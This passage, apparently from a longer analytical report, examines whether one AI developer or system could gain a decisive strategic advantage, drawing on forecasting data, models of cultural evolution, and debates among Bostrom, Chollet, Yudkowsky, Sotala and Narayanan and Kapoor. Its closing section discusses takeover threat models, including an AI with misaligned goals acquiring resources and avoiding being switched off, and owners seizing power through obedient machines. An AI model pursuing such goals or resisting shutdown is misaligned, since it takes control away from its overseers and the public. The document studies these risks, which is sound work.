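Christiano's argument depends on technology spreading. Grace adds that AI could be far more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different people and organisations ran copies of it for their own purposes. Most technologies have spread in this way. She suggests that the inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret to seize power alone, even though writing would have looked like a good way to speed up further progress.

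AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes a common version of this view, in which AI will spread gradually among many projects, as industry did, and coalitions will form against any project that gets ahead. Its author, Daniel Kokotajlo, instead thought that one project could still win. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and he offered an improved version.

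He defines a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, which leaves the question open. At that pace, a three-month lead equals 2.5 to 25 years of industrial progress. An army with weapons two years newer than its enemy's can easily lose, but a 25-year lead is a large advantage. Coalitions would also have to form much faster, and diplomacy might not speed up along with the technology.

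A leader could also pull far ahead without an intelligence explosion. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In the model, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, typically either the lead faded as technology spread or even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. The model assumes that AI is reliable and can perfectly replace human workers, so it is better evidence that both outcomes are possible than of how likely each is.

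### How far apart the developers are

The leading companies are now closer together than they were when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. In March 2026, 22 points separated the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). With that gap, people would be expected to prefer the first-place model's answer to the fourth-place model's only about 53% of the time. In late November, Parekh gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score.

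Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date of the best ones available on 3 December with the date a closed model first reached the same score. The table also includes the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023, which Epoch AI put at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

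| Model or group | Time behind | Value if ability doubles yearly | Value if it doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days | 1.2 times | about 100 times |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days | 1.4 times | about 6,400 times |
| Chinese models, on average | 7 months | 1.5 times | about 38,000 times |

The gap between open-weight and frontier models depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, but six to seven months in cybersecurity. Britain's AI safety institute put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.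 Developers can prepare a model for a public test, even by accident, so the private results are probably more trustworthy.

All these figures compare publicly available models. In an intelligence explosion, the gap between companies' unreleased models would matter most, but outsiders can't measure it. OpenAI and Anthropic both used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, which hints that their internal systems were also close in ability.

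However, equally capable models don't make their owners equally powerful. A small country that downloads an excellent model gets the knowledge in it, but not the chips to run as many copies as a large AI company could.

### What gave humans their power

Bostrom's argument also assumes that intelligence brings great power. The usual evidence is that humans, rather than chimpanzees, run the planet. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued instead in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success mainly to knowledge that accumulates over generations, and that no individual is clever enough to work it all out alone.

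Henrich describes an experiment in which two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from someone else. He also discusses European explorers who got lost in places where other people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior. They ate nardoo, a local fern, without preparing it the way Aboriginal people did, and both men died. Having human brains did not save them, because they lacked the knowledge people needed to live there.

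In an earlier paper, *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich modelled how a group gains or loses a skill. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average level of skill then changes by:

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who improves on the original. Skill rises only if N, the number of learners, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, the group needs about 600 learners. For a more difficult skill, with α nine times β, it needs about 4,500. In a smaller group, people gradually forget the skill. Henrich used this to explain why Tasmanians lost their ancestors' bone tools.

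Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea on ten Pacific island societies in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010). Islands with more people generally had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71.

Ten islands are a small sample, and critics dispute the conclusion. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016) that the evidence from other societies is inconsistent and that the models rely on unrealistic assumptions about whom people copy. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food sometimes predicts tool complexity better than population size does. Tasmanians may also have stopped making some tools because they no longer needed them. These are good objections to a simple rule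 about population, but they don't weaken the evidence that individuals depend on inherited knowledge.

If Henrich is right, a single brilliant machine would gain less power from its intelligence than Bostrom's argument suggests. Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, and almost everything that makes people powerful today has appeared since then. The rest of the world would still have its accumulated knowledge, its tools and billions of people who could use them.

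But the same theory suggests that machines could gain a great deal by working together. They start with much of what people have written down, and whatever one copy learned could reach all the others. Because developers can copy a program exactly, a small group of machines wouldn't lose skills as a small group of people might. In Henrich's equation, however, the benefit of numbers depends on β, the variation among learners, and a million identical copies may vary very little.

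### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence always fits a particular body and environment, so a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long on the sea floor. In his view, most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, and no individual can improve all of that alone. He also thought that people with extraordinary IQs rarely achieve extraordinary things, and that science advances at a roughly steady rate even though scientists keep improving their own tools.

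Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepted that no mind works well in every possible world, but argued that ours has much structure that a general learner can exploit. Humans evolved on the savannah and could still work on the Moon, because the same physical laws apply there. Yudkowsky's side of this argument seems stronger, because it is hard to explain how one species came to live on every continent if its intelligence suits only one environment.

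Civilisation can't fully explain human power either. Chimpanzees raised in human homes are surrounded by language and tools, but they have never learned to hold a conversation or run a shop. A brain has to be good enough to absorb a culture before the culture can make it powerful. These chimpanzees don't show whether a brain better than ours would absorb and extend culture much faster, which is the important question for AI.

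Evidence from very able people counts against Chollet's claim about IQ. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) cites a long study of exceptionally talented children. About 1% of the general population hold a patent. Among people in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter held one, as did 19% of a group selected at a level of one in 10,000. So ability keeps making a difference well above the average. However, holding a patent is a far smaller achievement than dominating the world, and these people also had better access to good universities.

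### Limits on prediction

Controlling events requires predicting them to some extent, and some systems are very hard to predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argued that this unpredictability puts a fundamental limit on how intelligent any decision can be.

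Human affairs may be even harder to forecast. In a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting political events years ahead. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein suggested imagining that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived female. The twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody could have foreseen how.

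Sotala accepts these limits but sees no reason to think humans are already close to them. In a later forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run, the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. They often did this in a few hours a day, without special expertise. Experts' mental simulations tend to involve only about three causes and six steps, while a computer model can include thousands of variables. People once thought of weather forecasting as guesswork, but it became much more reliable with better theory and instruments.

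Sotala also points out that a powerful actor doesn't need a perfect plan. A chess master can't work out the whole game at the first move, but can respond to each position better than a beginner. Skill also improves the odds in war and poker, despite their uncertainty. Similarly, an AI that failed to foresee a crisis might predict its consequences better than anyone else. Chaos therefore limits a superintelligence's ability to guarantee an outcome more than it limits its advantage over a human opponent, who faces the same chaos.

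His argument is weaker on speed. He concludes that an AI might become a dominant actor within days or weeks, because he found no convincing minimum for the time it would need. But the lack of a known minimum is not evidence that it could happen that quickly. He suggests that an AI could learn about people from the huge amount of human behaviour recorded online, without waiting for new interactions. Those records contain no examples of governments, companies or the public responding to a superintelligence. The AI would have to learn how they respond by observing them, and it could do so only as fast as they reacted.

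### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main limits are social. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and their adoption. Each stage has its own speed, and the later ones depend on people changing how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand proof of safety.

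They also argue that people confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans are powerful because of their technology. If people use AI to increase their own abilities and keep control of important decisions, a more intelligent system need not become more powerful. Keeping that control may become harder as competitors save time and money by giving AI more freedom.

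There is good evidence that organisations adopt AI slowly on average, including the small rise in finished software despite a large increase in AI-written code. But for a decisive advantage, only one organisation needs to adopt it quickly, and AI companies already use it for most of their own programming. If everyone else is slow, the fast organisation's lead grows. It would still need suppliers, electricity, customers and government permission, so the pace of the rest of society would still partly limit its own.

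A second reply is that AI could help plan its own introduction, whereas electricity couldn't redesign a factory. This might shorten the technical work considerably, but it would help less with laws, contracts and distrust, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to cause much of the delay.

### Tests of forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They also predicted that it would not do meaningfully better at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both abilities would matter a great deal to an actor seeking power, and researchers have now measured something close to each.

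The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that compare bots with professional forecasters. The professionals led in the early rounds, but AI has improved a great deal since, so that lead is weak evidence for the first prediction.

Teamwork may help machines more than it helps people. In the tournament Sotala describes, forecasters who shared information in teams did better than equally trained people working alone, although they could share it only as fast as they could read and write. Parts of an AI system could work on different sides of a question and exchange findings much faster. But if forecasting bots reached the level of good human teams and stayed there for several rounds while AI improved in other ways, that would be good evidence that nobody can know much more about such questions in advance.

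In published debate experiments, AI has often been more persuasive than its human opponents. This doesn't refute the second prediction, because changing your mind in a debate isn't the same as acting against your own interests. Software may also learn which arguments suit a particular person. In a study that Sotala cites, a program that used people's Facebook "likes" judged their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did.

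Still, changing an opinion is a much smaller achievement than getting people to hand over control of a company or an army. In a contest between rivals, each side would have persuasive AI, and people would learn to be suspicious of it. Greater ability probably brings real advantages in dealing with people, but none of these experiments comes close to showing a decisive one.

### Why it matters for catastrophic risk

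A group could use AI to develop a weapon that kills a huge number of people, even if the group couldn't rule the survivors. The case against decisive advantages is therefore only partly reassuring. If that case is right, a permanent takeover by one actor is less likely, but many actors could still have the ability to cause a catastrophe.

Fast growth would also leave less time to correct mistakes. Ord worries that recursive self-improvement would speed up AI more than it speeds up safety research, public debate or companies' deliberations. Forethought expects a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions, including who owns resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. Its researchers argue that people can't leave all of these decisions to a future superintelligence, because some will come before it is available or trustworthy.

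Concentrated power would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Governments and companies currently depend on large numbers of people, who can refuse to carry out an order, go on strike or tell a journalist. An organisation that could replace most of its staff with obedient machines would no longer face that check. Forethought calls one result "human takeover", in which whoever controls superintelligence seizes power. A company with a small lead over its rivals might be able to seize power in one country long before it could do so worldwide.

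The other possibility is that the AI's goals differ from those of its owners. Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, since being good at achieving goals doesn't determine which ones to pursue. Many different goals would also give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Developers can't yet reliably check what goals a system has. If a weak system has the wrong goals, people can notice and retrain it, but they might never get the chance with one that has a decisive advantage. Ord adds that if AI systems build their successors, a single system with the wrong goals could pass them on to every later one.

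These dangers are greatest if growth is fast and the leader's gains don't spread, conditions that Bostrom's argument also requires. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower gets much better results by acting while the gap is still small. Intervention can often delay or prevent an advantage that comes from reinvesting profits, but it generally has little effect on one that comes from an intelligence explosion already under way. Early data can't reliably distinguish an explosion from ordinary fast growth, so governments trying to prevent one would have to act before they could be sure it was happening.
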